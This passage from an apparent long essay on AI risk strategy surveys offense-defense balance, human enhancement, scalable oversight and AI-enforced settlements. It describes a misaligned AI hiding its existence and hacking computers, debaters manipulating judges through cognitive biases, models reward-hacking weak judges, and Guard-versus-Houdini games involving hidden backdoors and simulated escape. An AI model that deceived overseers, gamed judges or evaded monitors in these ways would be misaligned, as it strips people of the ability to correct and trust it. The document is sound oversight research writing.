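1. Influence over the distant future comes mostly from things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money, computers, land and political support.
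2. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of these resources. Whatever it could do to gain more, people with 1 percent and an equally capable aligned AI could do too.
3. If people control the other 99 percent, they can divide into 99 groups of the same size as their rival, each following the rival's best strategy.
4. The hundred competitors are now in the same position, so each can expect to end up with about 1 percent of the influence, and people keep 99 percent between them. They could do better still by working together to shut the rival down.

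The argument depends on its second step, which fails in several situations. In the worst of them, the AI gains from destruction. It could start a war, a pandemic or a famine that kills people but leaves its own computers running. Its opponents cannot copy this, because a virus that kills people does not harm software. Step four is about shares of influence, which would not help the people killed.

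Secrecy is another advantage for a runaway AI. If it has hidden its existence, the 99 groups don't know that they have an opponent. A defensive AI that does what its owners want would also normally have to obey the law and respect other people's property, while a runaway system can break into any computer it finds.

Wei Dai replied to Christiano that people may be unable to understand a complex strategy well enough to adopt it, and that an AI that defers to its users' wishes will also defer to their mistakes. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that judges which resources matter with all the knowledge an unaligned AI would have, while keeping its users in control. The two did not settle whether one system can do both. Christiano added that people who know how to align AI may still give their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time.

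The speed of growth also matters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Buterin pointed out that ordinary exponential growth preserves ratios of power, while faster growth increases the leader's relative advantage. If AI ability doubles every year, a developer six months behind always has about 71 percent of the leader's ability. Suppose instead that ability grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), rising ever more steeply as the date t approaches T, and that the follower reaches each level six months after the leader. Five years before the follower's T, the leader is 11 percent ahead. One year before, it is twice as capable, and seven months before, seven times as capable. This growth makes the world safer if the leader is defending everyone, but if the leader is a misaligned system, even a majority of slower systems may be unable to stop it.

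### What happens when both sides spend more

Advanced AI would give both attackers and defenders far more skilled labour. Whether that helps defence depends on how the balance between them changes as both sides' resources grow, which Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model formally in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They use a contest success function, which gives the attacker's chance of success for every combination of spending by the two sides, and examine whether that chance rises or falls as both sides' spending increases together.

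In models of land invasion and of hacking, the attacker's advantage first rises and then falls as both sides invest more. In an invasion, a few guards cannot cover a long border, but a few invaders cannot conquer much either. As both forces grow, more invaders get through the gaps, until the defenders have enough troops to cover the whole line. After that, growth on both sides helps the defence.

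A small example with invented numbers shows the same pattern in software. A program contains 20 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Either side can find 90 percent of the flaws with one unit of effort, 99 percent with two and 99.9 percent with three. The defenders repair whatever they find before anyone can use it, so the attackers can use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed. If each side finds a share s, the expected number of usable flaws is 20 × s × (1 − s).

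| Effort by each side | Share of flaws each finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

Extra effort on both sides helps the attackers up to the third row and the defenders after that. More importantly, the defenders' effort then limits what attackers can achieve by spending more. An attacker with an unlimited budget would find all 20 flaws, but against three units of defensive effort, the chance that any of them still works is about 2 percent.

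This result assumes that the number of flaws is finite and that repairs are permanent. If every new version of the program brings 20 new flaws, and the defenders spend three units on each version, an unlimited attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting in at least once over 50 versions. The example also shows that security can get worse before it improves. A society that moves from the second row to the third spends six times as much on security but becomes easier to attack.

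### Software

Computer security comes closest to meeting those assumptions, because a program is a finite text that its owners can change. Defenders can also use verified code, which rules out whole classes of errors, instead of searching for flaws one by one. *d/acc* lists other improving tools, including secure hardware and "sandboxes", which isolate a compromised program from the rest of the machine.

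Attackers are improving quickly too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that progress on its hacking tasks was faster than the earlier trend. These tasks do not measure how often an attack would get past a company's real defences, but faster progress leaves defenders less time to fix the weaknesses attackers are learning to find.

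One response is to give defenders the strongest models first. In the example above, a head start of one unit would leave attackers at most 2 of the 20 flaws, however hard they searched afterwards. There is some evidence that AI can use a head start well. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched widely used programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

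The 11 flaws that the systems found but did not repair suggest that repair is the weak part of the plan. AI helps everyone find flaws faster, but a repair protects only the machines whose owners install it, and hospitals and power stations often run the same software for decades. If attackers can turn a published repair into a working attack within hours, an owner who takes a month to install it is exposed for most of that month. Here too, the rate of repair matters as much as the number of failures. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment addresses this delay, since owners would have to pay for the harm their neglect does to others.

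In software, defence could plausibly gain a lasting advantage over attack. That would also help directly with misaligned AI, because a system that cannot break out of its own computers or into anyone else's has fewer ways to gain power. But AI systems can also attack people by means other than software.

### Biology

Human bodies are harder to defend than programs because nobody can rewrite them to remove a weakness, and nobody knows how many different pathogens could exploit one. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to protect billions of people against every pathogen that could work. Pathogens also make copies of themselves. If infections double every three days and a vaccine takes six weeks, 100 cases will grow to about 1.6 million by the time the first dose is ready.

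The most promising defences work against any airborne germ and are already in place when it arrives. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042, in a world where monitoring of sewage and social media has already stopped two outbreaks and buildings filter their air. Within a day or so of the new virus being sequenced, pocket air testers receive an update that lets them recognise it. People need only put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. About 60 percent do so, and the outbreak dies out in two months.

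A rough calculation shows when this would work. Let R₀ be the number of people each case infects when nobody takes precautions, f the share of transmission that clean air prevents, c the share of people who follow the rules, and k the fraction by which those people cut the infections they pass on. Each case then infects

R = R₀(1 − f)(1 − ck)

others, and the outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose that R₀ is 5, clean air prevents 60 percent of transmission, and the 60 percent who follow the rules infect 90 percent fewer people. R is then 0.92 and the outbreak fades. For a virus as contagious as measles, with an R₀ of about 15, the same measures give an R of 2.8 and the outbreak grows. To stop it, clean air would have to prevent about 86 percent of transmission if people still followed the rules, and about 93 percent if nobody did. That is a demanding standard for every home, bus and school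 in the world, though engineers know what they would have to build, and the equipment would protect against ordinary diseases in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project is less hopeful. *AI 2040* recommends substantial defences against biological weapons, but considers attack far easier than defence in this field and strongly prefers prevention. This is one reason it advises against publishing the trained parameters of the most capable models. Once anyone can download a model, removing its safeguards is trivial, and terrorists might use it to develop a weapon that air filters would not stop.

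Their example is mirror life, bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones, which biologists could in principle build. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through the biosphere and drive many species to extinction. Nielsen reports that several researchers who had been working towards parts of mirror life publicly gave it up after reaching this conclusion. Masks and clean indoor air would do little against bacteria that could also live in soil and kill crops.

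Buterin has since made a bolder case for biological defence. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario in which AI cures cancer and ageing by January 2029 and a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone around 2030. Buterin argues that a world with such medicine would probably also have wearable devices that print and inject a remedy for any infection or poison in real time. He admits that this argument does not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones.

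The reply assumes that the cures and the protective devices would spread at a similar pace. Someone would have to build and distribute billions of the devices in a year or two while, in the scenario, the most capable AI in the world tried to prevent it. Critics add that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any its opponents can describe. This makes it hard to gain confidence by ruling out methods one at a time, but it is no reason to think a better method always exists.

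### Persuasion and force

*d/acc* considers that AI might take over by hacking computers, by creating a plague, or by convincing people to trust it or distrust each other. Buterin's defences against the third include prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and Community Notes, a system on the social network X that attaches corrections to posts when users who normally disagree find the corrections helpful. These tools make it easier to establish facts in public, but they help less against an AI that has spent months becoming someone's closest adviser.

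A personal AI could warn its user about manipulation, but the user would then depend on that AI's judgement, and its makers would have to align it before the manipulative system appeared. People also cannot fix a weakness in human reasoning once and send everyone the fix, as they can with software. Persuasion looks more like biology in this way, though most victims of manipulation survive and can change their minds.

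In physical conflict, attack already has the advantage at the highest level of force. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear strike, and countries have avoided one since 1945 by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence works only on opponents who have something to lose and whom the victim can identify. It could restrain a state that owned a dangerous AI, but not a doomsday cult, and perhaps not an AI with copies in many places.

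### One lasting advantage for attack

Humanity is safe here only if defence holds in every field, whereas in the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues any one layer of protection is enough. If there are four fields and defence has a 90 percent chance of prevailing in each, independently of the others, there is a 34 percent chance that attack prevails in at least one. Each new branch of technology may add a field and so raise that chance.

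Nielsen expands on this weakness in a talk he wrote after the essay on recipes for ruin. He argues that superintelligence is dangerous mainly because of the power it confers, whether or not anyone loses control of it. A deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics made modern electronics and much of medicine possible, and it also led to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence could discover in years what would otherwise take centuries, and if one of its discoveries is a cheap way to kill most of humanity, the danger exists even if the machine did exactly as its owner asked.

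Nielsen expects that aligned systems will not reliably keep dangerous knowledge secret, because armed forces will not accept censored models, and neither will many open-source developers or people who believe that truth should be free. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen says developers can agree fairly easily on what it means to understand the world but will keep disagreeing about which truths are too dangerous. He concludes that alignment work may even increase the danger, because it makes superintelligence easier to sell but does nothing about the technologies superintelligence will uncover.

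Some of these discoveries would be harmless if the defence came first. In his earlier essay, Nielsen notes that long-range nuclear missiles would mean something different in a world that already had an effective missile shield. This is the best argument for d/acc, because the order of invention can determine whether a technology is ruinous. But he also describes "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. His most plausible candidate is a self-replicating machine that is easy to make and spreads across the planet. Something similar happened in nature when early microbes filled the air with oxygen and transformed conditions for all other life. The only protection against a dominant recipe is to keep anyone from developing it.

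Nielsen himself gives what he considers the best reply. Humanity also protects itself by controlling materials, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and using police and intelligence agencies, so it has never relied on withstanding every weapon after its release. In future it would have superintelligent help with all of these measures. It has also dealt with thousands of inventions by solving problems as they appeared. A reader of the talk strengthened the reply by pointing out that people often see dangers early. Physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists have warned about mirror life before anyone has made it. A superintelligence should be at least as good at foreseeing dangers, and its makers could align it to a rule against developing technology that human institutions cannot handle.

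Nielsen argues that solving problems as they arise will work well for a while and then fail, because AI may improve too fast for institutions to adapt and a simple attack may have no simple defence. That seems too pessimistic about foresight but roughly right about timing. Warnings about mirror life helped because only a few scientists had the skills to pursue it, and they chose to stop. If thousands of people had machines that could do the work, they could also learn from a warning what to look for.

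The larger problem with the reply is that it relies on screening, policing and bans on research, which stop people from acquiring a weapon. If a world depends on these measures, its safety no longer comes from defence outpacing attack, and it needs lasting institutions, perhaps including the preventive policing that Bostrom describes. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion about runaway AI in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He thinks that well-behaved AI would fail to stop it in many scenarios, because attack has the advantage and people would not trust their own AI with the powers it needed. He doubts that better cybersecurity or a more resilient society would be enough. The feasible remedies he sees are extreme, such as preventing anyone from building human-level AI or relying on friendly AI that does not accept human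 correction.

Defence also needs continued funding. Clean air and secure software protect many people who contribute nothing, so markets supply too little of them. Buterin complains that the leading projects in most of the fields he discusses are proprietary, which makes it harder for the public to trust them. He has designed ways of funding open ones. But after several decades without a pandemic, a government seeking savings might stop replacing air filters, just as it might cut a treaty's inspection budget.

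A reader of Nielsen's talk argued that imperfect defences only buy time, and that only a fully aligned superintelligence could provide lasting safety. Buterin thinks a pause would give people time to build defences that last. The evidence so far favours the reader's view of defence as a whole, though software may turn out to be an exception. Even so, the time gained from imperfect defences could be very valuable. Suppose that AI makes the chance of catastrophe 1 percent a year and that better defences prevent four-fifths of catastrophes. The chance of surviving 50 years rises from 61 to 90 percent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is still only 14 percent. People would have to use those 50 years to build something more durable.

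## Enhanced human oversight

One use for those 50 years would be to improve the people doing the building. The term "enhanced oversight" covers two different proposals. One is to raise human intelligence so that smarter people can solve alignment during a pause. The other is to give people at their current intelligence better ways to judge AI systems that outperform them.

### Why enhance people

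Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, are the best-known advocates of raising human intelligence. Carlsmith quotes a January 2024 MIRI strategy statement, according to which both men think humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. They want people to pursue cognitive enhancement first and leave alignment to those who have been enhanced. Carlsmith uses the term "enhanced human labor" for the work such people could do, which would be of much higher quality than anyone's today.

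The main attraction is that enhanced people keep human motives by default. A person with a better memory and quicker understanding presumably still loves their children and dislikes cruelty. Developers, by contrast, have to instil values in an AI and then check whether they succeeded, and nobody can yet do this reliably. Carlsmith cautions that an enhancement loses much of its use if it warps a person's values. He adds that it may prove easier to give an AI good motives than to preserve them in a copied brain, because developers put so much effort into shaping how their systems behave.

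### Choosing embryos

The slowest methods are the ones biologists understand best. In embryo selection, a couple having fertility treatment use genetic tests to choose which embryo to implant. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made an early estimate of how much this could raise intelligence. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This is about right if inherited differences explain half the variation in IQ, since half of the inherited variation occurs between siblings. The average gain is then 7.5 points multiplied by the expected maximum of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per embryo.

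| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for five generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, for ten generations | under 130 |

These figures assume near-perfect genetic prediction. In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and his colleagues calculated that, with the technology of the time, choosing the top-scoring embryo would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. The *Guardian* reported in October 2024 that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was promising customers more than six points, though this is the company's own claim. Either gain is far too small to produce people who could solve problems that today's best researchers cannot.

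Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw more potential in combining it with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. The philosopher Robert Sparrow points out in *Human enhancement for whom* that parents could then choose from thousands of embryos. Laboratories could also make eggs and sperm from the best embryos, cross them and select again, producing several generations within a few years. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs made from stem cells, but by 2025 nobody had made a usable human egg that way.

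Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt online), who works on strong human intelligence amplification, surveyed the options in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He warns that the numbers in its summary table are made up, so they reflect his hunches. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he asks whether raising human intelligence would increase or reduce existential risk from AI. He believes it would reduce the risk, but he invites counterarguments and allows that he might talk himself out of the work. One counterargument is that smarter people could build dangerous AI sooner. A pause that held would remove most of this danger, but enhancement without one might well make things worse.

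Supporters of genetic methods hope for much larger gains than selection has achieved. One of them thinks that a boost of two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, is very likely possible in a single generation, and that three to six standard deviations is fairly likely. His main uncertainty is whether the effects of helpful genes keep adding up or start to cancel out once a person has many of them.

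Raising children's IQ by six standard deviations instead of three would produce far more people of extreme intelligence. An IQ of 190 is six standard deviations above the average, and if the bell curve held that far out, about eight people alive today would reach it. Among 10,000 children with a boost of three standard deviations, about 14 would reach 190, compared with about 5,000 with a boost of six. No existing test can measure intelligence at that level, and nobody knows whether such people could solve alignment.

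### Editing adults and connecting brains

Any method that worked on adults would save the decades it takes for children to grow up. But while a laboratory can change an embryo's genes by editing a single cell, perhaps in a few hundred places, a treatment for adults would have to get editing machinery safely into a large share of the brain's about 86 billion neurons. Many of the relevant genes may also act while the brain is developing, in which case changing them later would achieve little. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* raises a similar problem for growing new brain tissue. Neurons that regrow after an injury sometimes connect wrongly, which does more harm than missing neurons.

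In the discussion of the *AI 2040* scenario, a reader asked why a variant with a longer shutdown left out human enhancement. A proponent of adult gene editing replied that he now considered his earlier published proposal far too optimistic. He no longer thought the method could work without big breakthroughs in editing genes and delivering the editors to the brain. He still wanted a large project to seek those breakthroughs, and was starting an organisation to map out the possible methods. But he thought genetic engineering of embryos was much easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades, so a scenario with a long shutdown ought to mention it.

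Another reader argued that brain-computer interfaces, implants that exchange signals with neurons, would transform the world even without further progress in AI if they raised intelligence by three or four standard deviations. One of the scenario's writers agreed that he would have written a different scenario in that case, but he did not expect implants to raise intelligence that much. The supporter of genetic methods also doubted that implants would help much.

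The small amount of information these implants can carry gives some reason for the doubt. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes, so an implant would need roughly 200,000 times as many channels to link two people as closely. Carlsmith also doubts that controlling devices by thought would improve people's work much, because their ability to operate machines is not what limits their thinking.

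### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would reproduce a person's brain in software accurately enough to preserve both abilities and motives. Carlsmith considers it especially important because emulations, like AIs, could be copied in large numbers and run very fast. No enhancement of a biological brain offers comparable advantages. An emulated researcher who thought 50 times as fast as a living one could do 50 years of work in one year.

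The technology is a long way off. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain with more than 500 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

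A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, including how strong each connection is and how it changes as the animal learns. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, in 1986, but nearly four decades later simulations reproduced only part of its behaviour. This is discouraging, but mapping is now far cheaper and researchers can record from many neurons at once. Another reader of the *Overview* thought emulation was closer than Benson-Tilsen's table suggests, citing a prediction market that put the chance at 48 percent by 2039. A third replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because traders have little reason to tie up their money for so long.

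An emulation would also have to have the values of the person it was copied from, and keep them through many years of subjective time and repeated upgrades. Carlsmith counts a copy that has lost its human motives as an AI, with all the usual alignment problems. Somebody would therefore have to check the emulation's values. This is much like the check that people cannot yet perform on AI, except that they could compare the copy with the original.

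### Judging a stronger AI

People can get help with overseeing AI even if they do not become cleverer. Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or AI systems they trust, can supervise AI that outperforms them. The simplest approach is to let people consult the AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that participants who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than either they or the assistant did alone, though the assistant was not trying to mislead them.

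Debate is meant to work even if an AI would deceive its judge when it could. The procedure has four steps:

1. Someone asks a question that the judge cannot answer alone, and two equally capable AI systems take opposite sides.
2. Over several rounds, each presents its case and attacks the other's.
3. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides which side is right.
4. Training rewards the winner, so that over many debates the systems learn whatever wins.

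The hope is that the honest side will win, because a lie gives its opponent something to expose. Suppose an AI defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. Its opponent asks whether the error is in the first or the second half, then halves the disputed part again. After ten exchanges, only one step remains. A judge who could not follow the whole argument may still be able to check that step. The method fails if the dishonest side can build an argument with an error that neither side can locate, or if the false step convinces the judge.

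Recursive methods use one layer of supervision to build the next. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer them, and the combined answers train a stronger assistant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and successively better models help train more powerful systems. As in the chain of automated alignment researchers, every layer depends on the initial human judgements, so an early mistake can spread to later layers.

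### How well debate works

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test with people, which had 507 participants. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and then chose again. By design, about half began with a mistaken view of the general subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

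This is encouraging for debate as a method, but random guessing would have scored 50 percent. Combining the votes of several judges, with some votes weighted more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion helped less, at least among similar judges. Judges who started in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that drop may be due to chance. These results complicate plans to automate oversight, which matter because people can judge only a tiny fraction of the output of millions of AI systems.

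Large panels could in theory make up for poor individual judgement. If 101 people each have a 57.6 percent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. A large panel will not help if something misleads its members in the same direction, and a skilled debater would look for ways to do that. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments to exploit known weaknesses in human reasoning, by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or by repeating early impressions. This moved the verdicts of 369 participants towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

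The size of the effect is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points), and the sample was too small to establish an effect for any one trick. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But a system trained over millions of debates could discover better tricks than the four that the researchers took from the literature.

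Training experiments show both the promise of debate and this danger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose as its accuracy fell. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent in training that used the correct answers. But in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, and they think critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restrains them.

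Debate also needs a critic that knows more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. It made no difference in the other two. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the condition makes sense. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges do 6.3 percent better on average when two advisers settle their disagreement together step by step, while stronger judges do slightly worse. The best procedure may therefore change as the gap between judge and AI widens, which is a problem for any institution that must choose one and keep it.

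### Scaling laws for oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. They had models play games in which a "Guard" tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. They rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

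There were four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by discussion and voting.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge plays the Guard.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and another model narrates and decides the outcome.

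In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis gained more, but mainly because they made fewer programming errors, as their working backdoors were no better hidden.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if people used nested oversight, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. If there are n steps and the Guard wins step j with probability pⱼ, oversight succeeds with probability

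p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

In an invented example, a game favours the Guard, which beats an equally capable Houdini 99 percent of the time, and the system people want to supervise is 800 points stronger than the one they trust. Supervising it directly works half the time. Supervising it in four steps of 200 points works about 88 percent of the time, because each step succeeds 97 percent of the time. Using ten steps lowers the chance to 85 percent, because there are more occasions to fail. If the game favours the Houdini, a single step is best, but even that is unlikely to work.

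With the best number of steps, the estimated chances of supervising a system 400 points stronger were as follows.

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. The chances fell further for larger gaps.

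These numbers are not forecasts, because the models are from early 2025 or before, they had been told to deceive, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. Engels and colleagues also treat the steps as independent, although a flaw that one supervisor misses may well get past the next. The slopes are more useful than the percentages, because they suggest that designers should look for tasks where extra ability helps the supervisor more than the system it supervises.

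### The error rate that survival requires

In the last of their four survival stories, Cappelen and colleagues have people detect and disable powerful misaligned AI. They think this oversight is unlikely to keep working for thousands of years, for these reasons:

- Every safety measure passes through something fallible, such as a human operator, a lie detector for AI or a shutdown switch.
- Over such a long time the standard has to be close to perfection, while the systems keep becoming more powerful.
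- AI can also help to improve safety, but danger and safety will not advance in step, and humanity has to survive every period when danger is ahead.
- Success undermines itself. If present systems are safe, developers will build stronger ones, and they will be tempted to give up a little control for a large gain in power.

A reasonable standard for existential security is a 1 in 100,000 risk of existential catastrophe a year, which gives humanity a 95 percent chance of surviving 5,000 years. Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators want the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000. To meet the existential standard, the overseers of all the world's AI would have to be ten times as reliable as that. If dangerous systems made 1,000 serious attempts a year, each could have only about a 1 in 100 million chance of succeeding.

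Four independent checks that each miss one attempt in 100 would reach that level. But if the checks shared a weakness, as alignment tests may, and one attempt in 10,000 got past all four, the yearly risk would be nearly 10 percent. People can also make mistakes when carrying out a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates the chance of such a mistake from the chance that the check itself passes a false claim. A check that fails once in a million cases is of little use if tired inspectors misapply it once in 100.

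Engels and colleagues express the same problem as a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to a half. If people have to repeat nested oversight at intervals of τ, and it fails with probability p each time, the half-life is

t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p).

With one attempt a year and a 1 percent chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50 percent after about 69 years. A pause could make attempts ten times rarer by limiting how often developers introduce stronger systems, which would lengthen that time tenfold.

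Stopping AI development at a fixed level of capability is the best answer to Cappelen and colleagues, whose last two arguments assume that AI keeps improving. If new capabilities brought one dangerous period a decade, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500 such periods. If governments stopped development, no new periods would begin, and overseers could learn from small failures. But somebody would have to enforce the stop for as long as the oversight was needed.

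### Could enhanced overseers do better?

Greater intelligence would reduce some of these errors, but the overseers could become a danger themselves. Carlsmith argues that the usual reasons for expecting AI to seek power apply about as strongly to beings with human motives. People feel safe around one another largely because society can restrain any individual. There is no long record of people declining to take over the world when they could probably succeed. Developers also want a safe AI to accept being shut down or altered, which humans do not readily do. So human motives would not make enhanced people safe if they had the same opportunities to seize power as a superintelligence.

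The danger depends heavily on the method. Several thousand unusually clever people who grow up in many countries, with families and ordinary jobs, would still have to obey the law and persuade everybody else. A million copies of one emulated person, running at 50 times human speed on one organisation's computers, could outthink every government trying to supervise them. Emulation, the fastest method, would therefore also need the most oversight.

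Enhancement could also divide society. Rich families and countries would probably get it first, and a gain of 45 IQ points would be a far larger advantage than an expensive school provides. Governments could offer it to everyone, as they do vaccination, but many parents would refuse on moral or religious grounds, and the gap might last for generations. Enhancement could also become another race between rival states. If the Chinese government saw American laboratories raising a generation of exceptional scientists, it might doubt that they would work only on alignment, and leave the agreement to pause AI development.

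Even without such a breakdown, the pause might end too soon. If genetic methods take 20 years to develop, the children need 25 years to become researchers and their work takes another ten, the plan needs 55 years. A pause with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 58 percent chance of lasting that long, but at 3 percent a year the chance falls to 19 percent. *AI 2040* provides a delay of ten years, so a child conceived at the start would still be in primary school at the end. ControlAI's 20-year prohibition is also too short. Of the proposals for international institutions, only one like MIRI's treaty, which could last for decades, would give the genetic route enough time. Once emulation existed, the research could take much less time, but nobody can say when that will be.

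### Where enhancement leads

Neither a permanent ban on superintelligent AI nor permanent supervision of misaligned AI by enhanced people looks self-sustaining. If humanity kept becoming more intelligent and never built a superintelligent AI, as some people imagine, it would avoid the alignment problem. But its safety would depend on a ban that bound every government and laboratory forever, while a more intelligent population found the ban ever easier to break. If enhanced people instead supervised misaligned AI, the arrangement would require an almost perfect record and trustworthy overseers in every generation.

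Enhancement and debate are more promising as ways to reach verified alignment, because they would then have to work only until researchers know how to build AI that is safe without constant vigilance. The researchers would still have to show that they had succeeded. Ordinary voters and rival governments would be judging the work of people much cleverer than themselves, just as a human judge must do with a stronger AI. If the enhanced researchers could produce a proof that a simple program can check, or a safety case that debate makes intelligible, nobody would need to take their word for it. Otherwise, the rest of humanity would have to trust the researchers as it would have had to trust the AI.

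## Handing enforcement to AI, and the danger of permanent misrule

Treaties, defences and oversight all need people to maintain them, and no generation can guarantee that the next will do so. One proposal is for governments to agree on a settlement and then build aligned AI systems to enforce it, so that it would hold even if later leaders wanted to abandon it.

*Freeing Thucydides* explains what such an enforcer would add. War is costly, so there is almost always a deal both sides would prefer to fighting. States fight anyway, partly because they misrepresent their strength and partly because they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. A declining power cannot rely on a rising one's promise of restraint, so it may attack while it still can.

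Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10. Today the leading state would win 70 percent of the time, so war is worth 60 to it and 20 to its rival. Both would prefer a permanent split of 65 to 35. But in ten years the odds will be reversed, and the rival will refuse to settle for 35 because it could get 60 by fighting. The leader expects this, so it attacks now. If an enforcer could impose a penalty of more than 25 on anyone who reopened the deal, the rival would do better to keep to the split, and the leader could safely accept it.

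No court can impose a penalty like that on a superpower. AI systems might be able to, if no advanced chip could run and no missile could fly without their approval. But *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that AI will be a weak enforcer when the deal starts and a much stronger one later. Governments would therefore have to maintain the deal themselves in its early years, and an AI that later became strong enough to punish a superpower could probably also rule one.

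### A single power at the top

In 2006, Bostrom named this kind of arrangement a singleton: a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI, or even a set of moral rules with effective means of enforcement. Even an AI that stopped anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence and left everything else to national parliaments would be a singleton.

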